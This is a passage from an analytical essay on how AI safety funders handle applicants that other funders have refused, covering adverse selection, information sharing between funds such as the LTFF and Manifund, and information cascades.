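Robert Miles's videos explaining AI safety are a possible example of work that a veto could have stopped. The ARM Fund says its team was the first to support them, through the LTFF, when other funders were sceptical of technical communication outside papers and dense blog posts, and it considers this one of its better grants. *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) also rated a $39,000 grant to Miles more successful than expected. The average audience for his videos had risen from about 20,000 views to 107,000. Sempere cautioned that it was still uncertain whether the videos produced researchers, donors or wider social change, so the case doesn't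 prove the sceptics wrong. A veto would also have stopped the project of an applicant in Linch's post who had "yellow flags" but whose later conduct gave no cause for concern.

Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals whom most of their contemporaries would have opposed. They cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War and probably would have lost a vote on the leak among the people with access to them. But they note that people may remember such mavericks' successes better than their failures. They also argue that even if acting alone has done more good than harm so far, this may be because other pressures held people back too much.

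*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people still conform, defer to their friends and risk losing money or promotion if they dissent, so another general rule against acting alone would slow progress further. It argues that opponents of an action should point to specific harms instead. Its historical examples, such as Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler, are weak evidence about grants because their opponents often didn't share their aims, whereas AI safety funders mostly share aims, as the unilateralist's curse model assumes.

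It is still reasonable to ask funders to name specific harms. If one funder says that an applicant published dangerous details against advice, another can check this and should be reluctant to pay until it has. If the first funder says only that a project seems risky, the second has little to check and should give the remark some weight without treating it as a veto.

### Are there documented cases?

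The public record shows very few AI safety grants that the funder later judged harmful, and there seems to be no clear case among them of a small funder supporting a project that another had refused as dangerous. The best-known disputed grant came from the largest funder, Open Philanthropy. Its *OpenAI General Support* (2017) explains the recommendation of $30m over three years for OpenAI, which began a partnership between the two organisations. Open Philanthropy also gained a seat on OpenAI's board.

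Critics think OpenAI has made AI advance faster and left less time to make it safe. In *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, one commenter defended Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI as a cheap way to gain influence over the company. The main danger the commenter saw was that the grant endorsed OpenAI and led people from effective altruism to work there, though the commenter guessed that their presence had been good on balance. A commenter in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?* rejected the idea that OpenAI might not have existed without Open Philanthropy. If that is right, the money itself probably did little harm, and the dispute is mainly about the endorsement and whether the board seat was worth it. Open Philanthropy doesn't appear to have publicly judged the grant harmful.

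Epoch AI is a more recent disputed case. In 2025 three of its employees left to found Mechanize, a start-up that aims to make full automation of the economy possible. People in the field disagree about whether this was harmful, and it is hard to say how responsible Epoch's donors are. Epoch's main funders evidently still think it is worth supporting. Epoch AI's *Support Us* lists $22.7m from Coefficient Giving and $451,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in October 2026 alone.

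Reviews of past grants may also miss harm because they aren't designed to detect it. Sempere examined 23 LTFF grants from 2018 and 2019, worth $803,650, mostly through quick searches of public information. He judged 11 at least as successful as expected, three less successful than hoped and three unsuccessful. He found too little information to judge the other six, which had received 36% of the money. His lowest category was "not successful", so a harmful grant would have been rated the same as one that achieved nothing.

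Sempere kept most of his individual assessments private, partly because a mistaken one could hurt the person concerned. An LTFF manager once acknowledged that the fund hadn't tracked its harmful grants well enough to name its ten worst, though it was working on this. So the shortage of public cases is only weak evidence that harmful grants are rare.

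## How do small funders and donors treat an earlier refusal in practice?

No small AI safety funder appears to have published a rule for handling applicants whom another funder has refused. Statements by the people involved suggest that practice varies a lot. The LTFF relied on Open Philanthropy's opinion of some applicants, Manifund lets each regrantor decide, and some private donors have tried to guess what the LTFF would do.

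### The LTFF's ties to Open Philanthropy

Until late 2023, the LTFF was too close to Open Philanthropy to give a fully independent second opinion on projects it had declined. Asya Bergal became the LTFF's chair in February 2021 and joined Open Philanthropy two months later. Max Daniel, who chaired the LTFF's sister fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund, joined Open Philanthropy in November 2022. In August 2023, Caleb Parikh, the head of EA Funds, wrote that over the previous year Open Philanthropy had paid all of EA Funds' operating costs (about $700,000) and a substantial part of the two funds' budgets.

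Open Philanthropy seems to have made little formal use of this position. According to Parikh, most of the LTFF's money came from other donors, and Open Philanthropy's grants had few restrictions. But he had talked several times with fund managers who wanted to give Open Philanthropy's views more weight in funding decisions. Neither he nor the Open Philanthropy grantmaker who assessed EA Funds thought this was necessary.

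Rebecca Kagan, a former LTFF manager, explained part of the reason in a comment on Bergal's reflections. The managers were busy, worked part-time and had little training, so they relied heavily on personal networks and other people's impressions of applicants. This made applicants they already knew of much more likely to get funding. New organisations with large budgets took especially long to assess, and for these larger grants the managers were more likely to rely on Open Philanthropy's evaluation of the person or organisation.

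If Kagan is right, refusals by Open Philanthropy probably hurt ambitious new organisations more than they hurt students asking for $20,000, because Open Philanthropy had usually never assessed the students. Students were more likely to have difficulty because nobody at the LTFF had heard of them. Kagan gave no figures, and other managers may have worked differently.

At the ARM Fund, the other managers read the lead investigator's assessment before giving their own scores, so the scores aren't independent. If the assessment mentions that Open Philanthropy declined the project, all the managers learn this before forming a view. Scoring by several managers should still make a fund less dependent on any one source of advice.

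By 2023 the LTFF often had even fewer opinions to average. Bergal wrote that only one manager looked at most applications by default, and that she provided the second check. She thought the fund had changed from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine". Bergal was also an Open Philanthropy employee, but that didn't commit her to following its decisions, and she had publicly warned against inferring much from Open Philanthropy not having funded something.

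### The separation of 2023

After FTX collapsed, both organisations wanted the LTFF to be more clearly independent. Daniel stepped down on 2 August 2023, and Bergal planned to leave in October. Parikh announced that EA Funds was unlikely to let an Open Philanthropy employee chair a fund again. He also said he would stop his regular meetings with Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy and talk to a different board member instead. A commenter, Daniel_Eth, pointed out that the plan applied only to chairs, so an Open Philanthropy employee could still be an ordinary fund manager.

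Parikh hoped the change would bring more varied views into grantmaking and make people more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy. He also wanted EA Funds to be able to support work it found highly promising even if Open Philanthropy didn't. An independent LTFF could be more useful to an applicant Open Philanthropy had refused, because its managers would have less reason to make the same decision.

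Separating the funds financially from Open Philanthropy took longer. Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grant with the two-for-one match, which was to run for six months and pay up to $3.5m to each fund. Zabel said the match was meant to give more weight to the judgement of people outside Open Philanthropy who had evaluated the funds themselves, and that donors shouldn't take it as a strong endorsement. She excluded very large donors, such as anyone giving the two funds more than $5m a year, because matching their donations could make the funds more dependent on the existing major donors.

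By 21 December, about $1.75m from other donors had secured the LTFF's full $3.5m match from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy was still providing two-thirds of the matched total, but the other donors now decided how much of its money the LTFF received, as long as the fund operated broadly as it had before. The EA Infrastructure Fund had claimed only $1.3m of its match.

When the Long-Term Future Fund later advertised for a full-time chair, it said the fund allowed "(some) worldview diversification away from Open Phil". The qualifier "some" seems fair, because nobody has published figures on whether the fund's managers became more willing to fund people whom Open Philanthropy had refused. Someone with access to the fund's records could check by comparing its acceptance rate for such applicants before and after Bergal left.

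### What Manifund asks of a regrantor

A Manifund regrantor can support a refused project without persuading any other grantmaker. Manifund expects most grants to begin with a conversation between the regrantor and the recipient, and to take less than two weeks after that. The regrantor writes an explanation, and staff check that the grant is legitimate, legal and in line with Manifund's mission. Neither step requires the regrantor to find out whether another funder has refused the project.

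Austin Chen doubted that Manifund would want to devote significant resources to addressing adverse selection, partly because he saw its grants as similar to seed investments. But he wrote in a comment on Linch's post that its examples had made him somewhat more inclined to check with other funders.

Manifund relies on publicity instead of requiring a second approval. It publishes the names of the regrantor and recipient, the amount, the project description and the regrantor's reasons. Manifund's *Why self fund your regranting* calls this information a public good. Later funders may also act on it, as Manifund thinks the SFF probably did with Timaeus.

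Publishing reasons works better for technical doubts than for personal ones. A regrantor can write that another funder found a research plan vague, and readers can look at the plan and disagree. A regrantor who hears in confidence that an applicant mistreated a colleague can't easily publish that, so the public explanation may leave out the most important reason for an earlier refusal. Manifund recommended the LTFF, the SFF or Open Philanthropy for grants unsuited to publication.

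Joel Becker's *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor* gives the fullest account of how a regrantor makes these choices. It lists eight grants totalling $51,000. Becker thought Open Philanthropy had "sort of" passed on two of the projects, ALERT ($8,000, given to Nuño Sempere) and Greg Sadler's organisation GAP ($10,000). So about a third of his money may have gone to projects that Open Philanthropy had considered but not funded. He described their history as complicated and doesn't say how it affected his decisions.

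Becker sometimes passed over projects that excited him, before other funders had decided on them, because he thought those funders could evaluate them more easily. Grantmakers with more expertise funded all of these projects. He was also reassured that most of the projects he funded later received significant money from others, and that several regrantors agreed with or deferred to his reasoning. But if they deferred to him, their support was not independent evidence that he was right.

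### What Manifund counts as a poor fit

In its reviews, Manifund worries more about projects that other funders have already supported than about projects those funders have refused. Richardson, in *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, looked for early-stage projects that needed money quickly, chances to use a regrantor's special knowledge, and "opportunities OpenPhil might miss". In its 2026 appeal, Manifund called $335,000 in grants to Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, less exciting than some others because Open Philanthropy and the SFF had already given $2m. Richardson came closest to treating a lack of funding as a warning when asking whether earlier funders thought less of Epoch's benchmark.

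According to the 2026 appeal, many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. The professional funds the best projects first, so the last ones are close to the funding bar, while a newcomer with good contacts may know of one excellent project that the professional has never seen. This is plausible for overlooked projects, but when the professional has already turned the project down, the argument holds only if the newcomer is right about something the professional got wrong.

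Manifund expects regrantors to find such projects through specialised knowledge and personal contacts. Becker found fewer this way than he had hoped. Only the GAP grant came from asking his network for recommendations, and one other, $7,200 for Robert Long's research on AI consciousness, came from private knowledge he would have had anyway. He also suspected that a regrantor's early grants look unusually strong because each regrantor hears of so few projects, and that quality would fall quickly as budgets grew. If so, bigger budgets might push regrantors towards projects that other funders already know about, including some that those funders have refused.

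### The Transformative AI Fund

The Transformative AI Fund has no public policy on earlier refusals. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* describes the funding it offers as "early-stage, fast, and tolerant of failure". Tolerating failure means accepting that many grants will achieve little, which is different from backing people whom other funders have turned down. When it launched the fund, EA Funds named coordination with other funders as one advantage of a fund over an individual donor, but didn't say what the team would do if another funder objected to an applicant.

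When the LTFF's managers reject an application but refer it to another funder, they presumably don't think the project is harmful, so the referral might even be a good sign. Parikh also advises the new fund, so the two funds are less independent than their separate teams suggest.

EA Funds published Parikh's reasons for giving the new fund a different name. He thought the LTFF's track record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, and he wanted donors to judge Lowe Lundin's team on its own results. By the same reasoning, Lundin's team could treat the LTFF's refusals as those people's opinions. *Transformative AI Fund*, a page for donors on Giving What We Can's charity recommendation site, says that the fund has a different team and that Giving What We Can hasn't yet evaluated it.

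### Donors who guessed what the LTFF would do

Some donors paid for projects because they were sure the LTFF would have funded them. Several told one of the fund's managers that they could simply fund the projects faster. According to Linch, the manager looked into the grants and found that the LTFF had already rejected several of the projects. The manager doubted that some of the others would meet the fund's bar.

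These donors relied on the LTFF's judgement, but they predicted its decision instead of asking whether the fund had already made one. This was a poor substitute because a donor who knows a project only from an impressive proposal will tend to predict approval. The proposal won't mention a disappointing earlier grant or a worrying reference.

Other funders make the opposite mistake. Dawn Drescher, a co-founder of the funding platform AI Safety Impact Markets, had heard of funders who assumed that if the LTFF hadn't funded a project in its field, something was probably wrong with the project. Drescher's account is second-hand, and the platform offered an alternative to this kind of funding. Still, the assumption is easy to make because the LTFF published its grants but not its refusals.

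A project could be missing from the LTFF's public grants for several reasons besides a refusal. Its founder might never have applied, or might still be waiting for a decision. The median response time from January 2022 to April 2023 was 29 days, but Bergal put the average across all years at 54, so some applicants waited much longer. The LTFF might also have funded the project privately, since 11% of the money it recommended in those 16 months went to grants it didn't report publicly. Even a refused project may have been promising, because when money ran short in 2023, Parikh expected to reject promising applications that would have met other funders' bars.

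Both mistakes matter more when many donors make them. If ten donors all predict that the LTFF would approve a project, their predictions may look like ten separate endorsements. When all ten take the LTFF's silence for a refusal, the project can go unfunded even though no funder has read the application.

### How much should a funder defer?

In the comments on Linch's post, Michael Dickens suggested deferring more to other evaluators in fields where most of them investigate for themselves, and doing more of your own checking in fields where they mostly follow each other. He thought evaluators might mostly investigate for themselves in effective altruism grantmaking and mostly follow each other in start-up investment.

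The worked example supports this rule. It assumes 1,000 projects, 30% of which are good, and funders who are all equally accurate. The table shows how the chance that a project is good changes if later funders sometimes copy an earlier refusal instead of judging for themselves.

| Refusals so far | Every funder judges independently | Later funders copy half the time | Later funders always copy |
|---|---|---|---|
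| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 2.6% | 6.7% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 4.5% | 10% |

Three independent refusals are good reason for a fund to give up on an ordinary project, but a refusal copied from another funder adds no evidence. A funder therefore needs to know how others reached their decisions before counting their refusals. Kagan's account suggests that AI safety funders' decisions may be less independent than Dickens supposed, at least for larger organisations.

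The rule also doesn't account for the skill of the grantmakers who refused. Parikh said, in reply to a question about hiring, that quite a few grants that seemed marginal to some people seemed pretty negative to others, particularly more experienced managers. One refusal by an experienced grantmaker who saw a danger should count for more than several by people who found the project unexciting.

Dickens imagined that funders might settle into a balance in which everyone bases N% of each decision on other people's views and the rest on their own checks. He didn't say how to find N, and each funder has a reason to raise it. If nine other funders are checking carefully, the tenth can save time by copying them, but if all ten think this way, hardly anyone checks.

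Another commenter, Niki Kotsenko, connected Dickens's rule with a 1980 paper by the economists Grossman and Stiglitz about financial markets. Suppose investigating a company is expensive and its share price immediately reflects everything the investigators learn. Other traders can then get that information from the price for free, so the investigators earn nothing for their work and stop doing it. The price then has no new information to reflect. Grossman and Stiglitz concluded that prices can reflect only part of what informed traders know, so that those who pay for information still earn a return on it.

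A charitable funder can't earn this return, because it gets no lower price or share of the profits when it discovers that a refused project is excellent. The checking therefore needs other funding, as when Open Philanthropy covered EA Funds' operating costs. Lightcone Commons normally charges funders a 2% fee for evaluators, though EA Funds says this fee was waived for the LTFF's contribution.

As a rough calculation, suppose that checking an application costs $2,000, each grant is $50,000 and poor projects achieve nothing. In the example, a fund that checks all 620 refused projects spends $1.24m on checking and $8m on 160 grants, 48 of them to good projects. That is about $193,000 per good project, compared with $87,500 for the foundation that judged all 1,000 first. The second look therefore pays off if a good project is worth more than about four times its grant. If good projects are worth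 ten times their grants, a fund that copies the foundation's refusals loses more in good projects than it saves on checking and grants.

### Funding only what nobody else will

Some funders go further and seek out projects without other support. They want counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happens with a grant and what would have happened without it. If Coefficient Giving would soon have funded a project, a donor who pays for it mainly saves Coefficient Giving money.

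In the worked example, a small fund that judged all 1,000 projects would approve 380, but only 160 of those would depend on it, because the foundation would approve the rest. If the fund waits and considers only the projects the foundation refuses, it approves the same 160. Waiting saves it the cost of 220 grants, and no good project loses funding. The fund's success rate falls from 63% to 30%, even though the 160 projects that depend on it have not changed.

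Stein-Perlman (2026), in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, warns new grantmakers about this winner's curse. (LARPing means live-action role-playing, and the essay, first published on the forum LessWrong on 23 March 2026, warns that many of its points don't come from real-world experience.)

Stein-Perlman also objects to trying to be the donor of last resort, calling this "generally uncooperative and bad". The essay doesn't explain why, but the problem is clear when two funders disagree about how to spend money. Suppose a small fund and a foundation both like a $100,000 project, and each thinks its own next-best grant would do twice as much good as the other's. Each would rather the other paid. If the foundation pays, it has less for the work it values, and the small fund has more for its own. If neither pays, the project runs out of money while they wait. If each funder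 valued the other's next-best grant as much as its own, neither would gain anything by waiting.

Waiting also changes how applicants behave. Stein-Perlman advises grantmakers not to reward people for holding back an opportunity until it is urgent, but a funder known for last-minute rescues does reward them. It may also attract applicants who exaggerate how little chance they have elsewhere. But its applicants have no reason to hide earlier refusals, so it should find it easier than most funders to ask what the earlier funders said.

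Stein-Perlman does not know how funders should share costs, but thinks it is often clear who should pay because funders have different niches. For example, the LTFF mostly left organisations with Open Philanthropy grants to Open Philanthropy, and the Transformative AI Fund focuses on small grants for new projects. A niche defined by project size or stage worsens the applicant pool less than one defined by other funders' refusals, because a project can be too small or too new for a foundation without being bad.

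Matching is another way to share costs, although Stein-Perlman considers most matching pledges deceptive because the large donor would often have given the money anyway. Open Philanthropy's match for the LTFF was better, since Zabel said unclaimed money would probably go to Open Philanthropy's other longtermist grants.

Becker tried to fill funding gaps without waiting for other funders to refuse. He looked for projects that were too small or too politically awkward for others, and for people who were little known or didn't realise they should ask for money. None of these reasons for lacking funding suggests a project is bad. Three of his eight grants went to people who, by his account, asked for funding only because of him. He also made some small grants to show interest without endorsing the whole project, partly so that funders wouldn't all wait for someone else to go first.

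## What do funders tell one another about applicants they declined, and should they tell more?

AI safety funders tell one another about applicants they declined, but irregularly, and often only when someone thinks to ask. They could usefully share more about the results of earlier grants and about serious misconduct. Sharing ordinary refusals is riskier, because the next funder may copy the refusal instead of judging the project.

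### What funders shared in 2023

The fullest public account is in the comments on Linch's August 2023 post about adverse selection. Caleb Parikh wrote that the LTFF and one team at Open Philanthropy had been exchanging information "semi-systematically" for about a year. He didn't name the team or say how many applicants they had discussed. He thought data protection and the general sensitivity of the subject still made it hard to share information about most applications.

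Manifund checked much less often. Austin Chen thought it had asked the LTFF or Lightspeed Grants about only 2 of its 20 or so grants, mostly because it didn't want to bother them. His count was rough and leaves out any proposal that Manifund dropped after hearing something bad.

Scott Alexander asked why grantmakers didn't have a private Slack channel where they could invite confidential messages about an applicant. Linch replied that he and his colleagues were working on something similar. He hoped it would include the LTFF, the EA Infrastructure Fund, Open Philanthropy's longtermist staff, Lightspeed, Manifund and perhaps a few European groups such as Longview. He didn't think they could coordinate systematically with universities, governments or rich individuals, so the plan left out the private donors who had been funding projects without knowing the LTFF had rejected them. Nobody seems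 to have said publicly whether the channel ever opened, and the LTFF has since closed.

Some information passes between funders without a formal channel, because the same people work for several of them. Oliver Habryka helped manage the LTFF, started Lightspeed and now runs Lightcone Commons. Granted AI's *1,000+ Opportunities* lists Ryan Kidd, a Manifund regrantor, among the three reviewers for grantmaking.ai's $1m round. If Kidd learned something worrying about an applicant as a regrantor, he would almost certainly remember it as a reviewer. Applicants can't easily tell when this happens.

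### Asking the applicant

The easiest way for a funder to learn of an earlier refusal is to ask about it on the application form. When a commenter on Linch's post suggested this, another, zchuang, replied that the LTFF already asked about Open Philanthropy refusals on its form, and thought that people generally told the truth because they had little to gain by hiding a refusal in a small community. Linch wanted a standard list of funders to ask about, but thought choosing them might be hard. The LTFF would learn very little from a National Science Foundation refusal, for example, while one from Lightspeed might matter.

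zchuang's argument is probably weaker now. Manifund lists 13 funders in its bulletin, and many applicants are new to the field. Someone who has sent off eight applications may leave one out by accident, or may not realise that grantmakers talk to one another. The form also can't reveal why a funder said no if the applicant was never told.

The wording of the question also affects what funders learn from applicants. The Global Health Funding Circle, a group of donors, asks which funders have supported the applicant's organisation. Applicants can answer that fully without mentioning any funders that declined them.

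### Passing on applications with consent

Funders are more open about forwarding whole applications. In a December 2020 Q&A thread, EA Funds said that the LTFF sometimes did this with the applicant's permission, though it did not systematically help its grantees find further money. Open Philanthropy and some investors had told EA Funds they would like to receive interesting applications. The EA Angel Group, a network of individual donors, also let applicants choose whether other funding organisations could see their proposals. The group was partly a response to funders hiding opportunities from one another.

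Funders differ on whether they may share an application if the applicant says nothing. Open Philanthropy's *What to expect when applying for a grant from the GCRCB team* says that the team, which funds capacity building, will occasionally share an application with another funder. Its forms ask for permission, and if a form doesn't ask, the team won't share. Selected outside advisers can see an application unless the applicant marks something as confidential. A 2026 call for proposals by Deena Mousa, who works on global health and wellbeing at Coefficient Giving, says that if the foundation can't support a promising project, it may share the application with other funders unless the applicant objects.

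The largest known transfer happened when the LTFF closed and its applications went to Lightcone Commons. According to EA Funds, Lightcone emailed the applicants who had agreed to this, and they didn't have to apply again. EA Funds also promised to tell anyone whose application it later passed to the Transformative AI Fund.

These applicants at least know where their proposals went, but EA Funds' announcement doesn't say whether the LTFF managers' scores and notes were sent too. An applicant who agrees to share a proposal may not expect the funder to share a referee's comments about them.

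Funders forward the projects they find promising, so forwarding mostly spreads favorable information. This helps a good project that the first funder couldn't pay for, but a grantmaker who thinks an applicant is dishonest has no reason to forward the proposal. The next funder is then no better informed about the applicants it most needs to avoid.

### Checks with the community health team

When concerned about an applicant's conduct, some funders consult the community health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which handles complaints about people in the effective altruism community. In 2023, the team's work included telling other groups and organisations about known problems, according to the Centre's *Community Health & Special Projects*. The team rarely comments on EA Funds' grants. When it does, it might say that several people have felt uncomfortable around an applicant and advise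 against paying that person to organise events.

A commenter on the 2023 update pointed out that some members of the team also advised EA Funds. The commenter worried that, because the team hears mostly complaints, someone who had unknowingly made one person uncomfortable at an event might later lose a grant over it. This worry is reasonable when there is only one report. A funder can reduce the risk by asking how many people complained independently and whether anyone has heard the applicant's side.

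The team also can't pass on everything it hears. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Community health team confidentiality policy* (2024) lets people who report a problem limit how the team responds, for instance by asking it to do nothing unless someone else also complains. The team generally follows such wishes, with exceptions for serious danger and legal duties. A funder that asks about an applicant and hears of no concerns therefore can't assume there are none, because the team may have promised not to mention a complaint.

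The team probably knows less about AI safety applicants from outside effective altruism. In 2023 it was considering doing more in AI safety, but its interim head acknowledged that it would have fewer ways to act there.

### Why funders don't publish their refusals

Publishing every refusal with reasons would solve the problem of funders not knowing about them. Linch gave five reasons why the LTFF didn't do this:

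- Its assessments may contain private information that it can't share.
- Writing up the reasons takes time, may be politically unwise and can look like "punching down" at people with less power.
- The managers' choices are highly subjective, and publishing them could lead other funders to copy them.
- Other funders often don't think to ask whether the LTFF has rejected a project, and applicants don't always say.
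- Applying would become more costly if the fund might publish something negative, which could put off promising people.

The fourth reason explains why information doesn't reach other funders, but it isn't an argument against publishing and may even be a reason to publish. The last reason matters most for adverse selection. If publication discouraged the strongest applicants, who have other options, the fund would know more about its applicants, but the pool would be weaker.

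### What checking costs

Asking other funders privately avoids some of these problems, but Chen pointed out that each check delays the applicant's answer and interrupts someone at another fund. If the LTFF had asked five other funders about each of the 263 applications it approved in the year to March 2023, it would have sent about 1,300 questions, or five every working day, with the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff.

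A funder who waits for every reply is delayed by the slowest one. Chen considered giving other funders a fixed deadline, such as 48 hours, before a grant goes ahead. If each of five funders has an 80% chance of replying by then, the chance that all five do is only a third. With 12 funders, it is 7%. A deadline also makes silence hard to interpret, since a grantmaker who says nothing may know of no problem, be on holiday or feel unable to repeat what they know.

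Chen thought that funders with fixed rounds could check with less work by sending a list of 40 likely grantees and asking for warnings about any of them. He suggested that funders that accept applications all year check only larger grants, perhaps those above $50,000.

That threshold would exempt most of Manifund's regrants and the LTFF's average grant. This makes sense if the main concern is wasting money, because checking a small grant can cost more than it saves. The exemption is harder to justify if the concern is harm, since $15,000 can pay for a residential course where the organiser has power over newcomers. A funder worried about harm might do better to check whenever a project gives the applicant authority over other people or access to dangerous information, whatever the budget.

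### What one funder should tell another

Linch drew up lists of what one funder should and shouldn't tell another in private. The table combines them.

| What the first funder knows | Should it tell the second? |
|---|---|
| The proposal fell below its funding bar | No |
| An earlier grant produced poor work that anyone can read | No, especially if the second funder knows the field |
| Something it heard in confidence, such as a family tragedy that stopped a project | No |
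| It has funded the applicant before | Yes, unless it promised to keep this from other funders |
| Its opinion of earlier work that the second funder can't see | Yes |
| Evidence of a character problem | Yes, if the source agrees |
| Its own conclusion about a character problem, if the source doesn't agree | Yes, but only the conclusion |
| An expert's view that the work isn't new or isn't good, in a field the second funder doesn't know | Yes |

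Linch generally wanted to share only what the second funder couldn't work out for itself. He made an exception for expert opinions, which another funder could in principle seek out, because he doubted that busy grantmakers would always do so. His example was an applicant with papers in the top journals of a field where insiders know that such papers are easy to publish.

Another commenter, Tiresias, agreed with Linch about character problems and funding bars but disagreed about the other kinds of evidence. Tiresias thought a funder could report poor results from a grant it had assessed directly, but should withhold an expert's remark about weak performance so that the next funder could find its own expert.

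Farid, an invented applicant, asks a fund for $60,000 to study whether language models can tell when someone is testing them. The fund scores his proposal slightly below its bar. It had paid for an earlier paper of his, now public, which it thought mediocre. He had told its staff in confidence that he finished that paper late because his father was dying. Under Linch's lists, a second fund would learn only about the earlier grant. It would have to read the paper and judge the new proposal for itself.

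This treats Farid fairly, but it means funders don't share the most common kind of refusal, one based on the merits. If the first fund refused him for that reason, its refusal is still evidence about the project, and in the earlier worked example it would have cut the odds that the project was good to a quarter. The lists therefore do little about ordinary adverse selection and are mainly useful for preventing harm.

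The second applicant, Wilhelmina, wants $90,000 for a summer school on AI and biology. The first fund once gave her a grant to write a confidential report, and its staff found copied passages in it. A biologist told them that the teaching method she calls new is standard. A former colleague said that she had failed to pay two assistants, but asked the staff not to repeat the details. The first fund could pass on its opinion of the report and the biologist's view. It could not repeat the claim about the assistants, but could say that it had serious doubts about how she treats people who work for her.

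The second fund now has a conclusion without the evidence for it. The colleague may be right, or may have quarrelled with Wilhelmina over something else. The second fund can still ask how many people the first fund spoke to, whether any of them had a dispute with her and whether she had a chance to reply. It can also ask her for the names of former staff and call them. The warning is most useful if it prompts the second fund to make these calls.

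### Warnings the applicant never hears

Yellow, the commenter who had argued for giving people a second chance elsewhere, thought most private warnings shouldn't exist. Yellow said most of Linch's reasons against publishing a refusal apply just as much to circulating it in private. If information is too sensitive to publish, it may also be too sensitive to share with a dozen grantmakers. Other funders can also copy a subjective judgement they hear in private, which the applicant has no chance to correct.

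Yellow suggested instead that funders publish serious findings, such as plagiarism or fabricated data, and drop most of the others. Funders would still warn one another privately in rare borderline cases, such as when someone had repeatedly failed to deliver on small grants.

This would work for plagiarism, which readers can check by comparing two texts, but it works badly for Wilhelmina's assistants. A public accusation could identify the colleague and expose the fund to a libel claim. If the fund then said nothing, the next funder might put Wilhelmina in charge of 20 students. Yellow's rule would protect applicants from rumours, but it would give less protection to the people who might work under them.

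Weeatquince, who had applied for grants, suggested a simpler limit because they weren't comfortable with funders telling one another things they wouldn't tell the applicant. Under this rule, the first fund would have to tell Wilhelmina that it had concerns about how she treated staff before telling anyone else. She could then show pay records or explain what happened. The rule would prevent some warnings based on frightened sources, since telling the applicant even a vague version could reveal who had complained. Still, it seems a good default, with exceptions where someone might face retaliation.

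Applicants most clearly need a chance to reply to warnings when serious problems are rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 applicants have seriously mistreated someone, and that funders issue warnings about 80% of them and, by mistake, about 2% of everyone else. Funders would then issue 16 justified warnings and about 20 unjustified ones, so more than half of the people with a warning would have done nothing seriously wrong. These figures are invented, but any system that looks for a rare problem in a large group faces the same difficulty. If every funder treated a warning as final, about 20 innocent people would lose access to the whole field.

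Linch partly allowed for this by setting a much higher bar for sharing doubts about competence than doubts about character. But a false claim about someone's character can do them more damage, so it needs better evidence even if funders have more reason to share it. For example, if Linch had been able to use a shared channel to post his early worries about the applicant whose "yellow flags" came to nothing, the grantmaker who funded that person might not have done so.

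### How one refusal can become ten

When funders learn of one another's decisions but not their opinions, a single refusal can lead all the others to refuse too. Economists call this an information cascade, a mechanism Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described in 1992. It can happen even when no one is lazy or irrational.

In the earlier example, the first funder declines 620 of 1,000 projects, and 60 of those declined are good. Suppose every funder wants at least an even chance that a project is good.

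Even a project the second funder likes has only a 30% chance of being good, so the funder turns down all 620, whether it likes them or not. The third funder learns nothing from these refusals and does the same. Ten funders could refuse a project even though only the first one's opinion affected the outcome, and the 60 good projects would never get money.

Sharing opinions would break the cascade. Suppose the second funder tells the third that it liked the project but was put off by the earlier refusal. If the third funder also likes the project, the chance that it is good rises to 63%, and the third funder can support it.

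A fund can help by writing down its own score before it asks anyone else, and by passing on that score instead of only its final decision. This is an inference from the example, and none of these funders is known to do it. Passing on the score also conflicts with Linch's rule against sharing that a proposal fell below the bar, though a favourable opinion of a refused project is surely safe to share.

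A cascade of rejections is less likely among funders who, like seed investors, accept a low chance of success. A fund that accepts a 30% chance would still back projects it liked even if other funders had declined them.

### What credit bureaus do differently

Banks share much more about borrowers than grantmakers share about applicants. Marco Pagano and Tullio Jappelli modelled why in *Information Sharing in Credit Markets* (1993). In their model, each town's bank knows the local borrowers well, but some borrowers move to other towns. The bank in the new town can't tell the safe newcomers from the risky ones, so it offers them all the same interest rate. If that rate is too high for the safe ones, they don't borrow, and the bank lends only to the risky ones. When banks exchange records, the new bank can see each newcomer's history and offer the safe ones a better rate.

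Pagano and Jappelli found that banks gain more from sharing records on borrowers when borrowers move often and differ a lot in how risky they are. Banks are less willing to share when they fear competition, because their records give them an advantage over rivals. Sharing raises total lending if safe borrowers had been staying away, but may lower it if banks lend less to the risky borrowers they can now identify.

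Applicants for AI safety grants often move between funders, and a charitable funder loses little if another one pays for a good project. On this model, funders should be more willing to share information than banks are. Their reluctance must have other causes, such as staff time, confidentiality and the risk of being wrong about someone. Sharing information can raise or lower the amount banks lend, and it might similarly reduce the number of grants if some applicants now get funded only because nobody knows their history.

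But credit records consist mainly of facts, such as how much someone borrowed and whether they paid on time. They may show that a person applied for a loan, but not normally that the bank refused it. Grantmakers could likewise share what they paid for, whether the grantee reported back and what the grantee produced. Such a record would have revealed the LTFF grantee in Linch's post who produced no results and gave no explanation, without disclosing which applicants had been declined.

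Borrowers also have legal protection. Under the American Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that turns someone down because of a credit report must say so and name the bureau that supplied it. The applicant can then get a free copy and dispute any mistakes. The bureau usually has 30 days to investigate and must delete what it can't verify. It must also drop most negative entries after seven years. A message between two grantmakers has no such time limit, and the applicant may never learn that it exists.

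Effective Ventures' *Privacy Policy* (2026), which covers EA Funds, says that other organisations may pass it information about people it is assessing, and that it may ask informal advisers to help with a grant application. British data protection law may let the applicants it covers get a copy of the information held about them and have it corrected or deleted. But they won't think to ask unless they suspect that someone has said something about them. Funders could fix this without any new law by telling applicants when a warning from elsewhere affected the decision.

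### Feedback that applicants can pass on

If funders told applicants why they had declined them, applicants could pass the reasons on to other funders themselves. When a funder asked Weeatquince about earlier applications, Weeatquince shared the feedback and said which parts of it seemed fair. This lets the second funder learn the reason for the refusal and the applicant respond to it, without the funders having to discuss the applicant privately.

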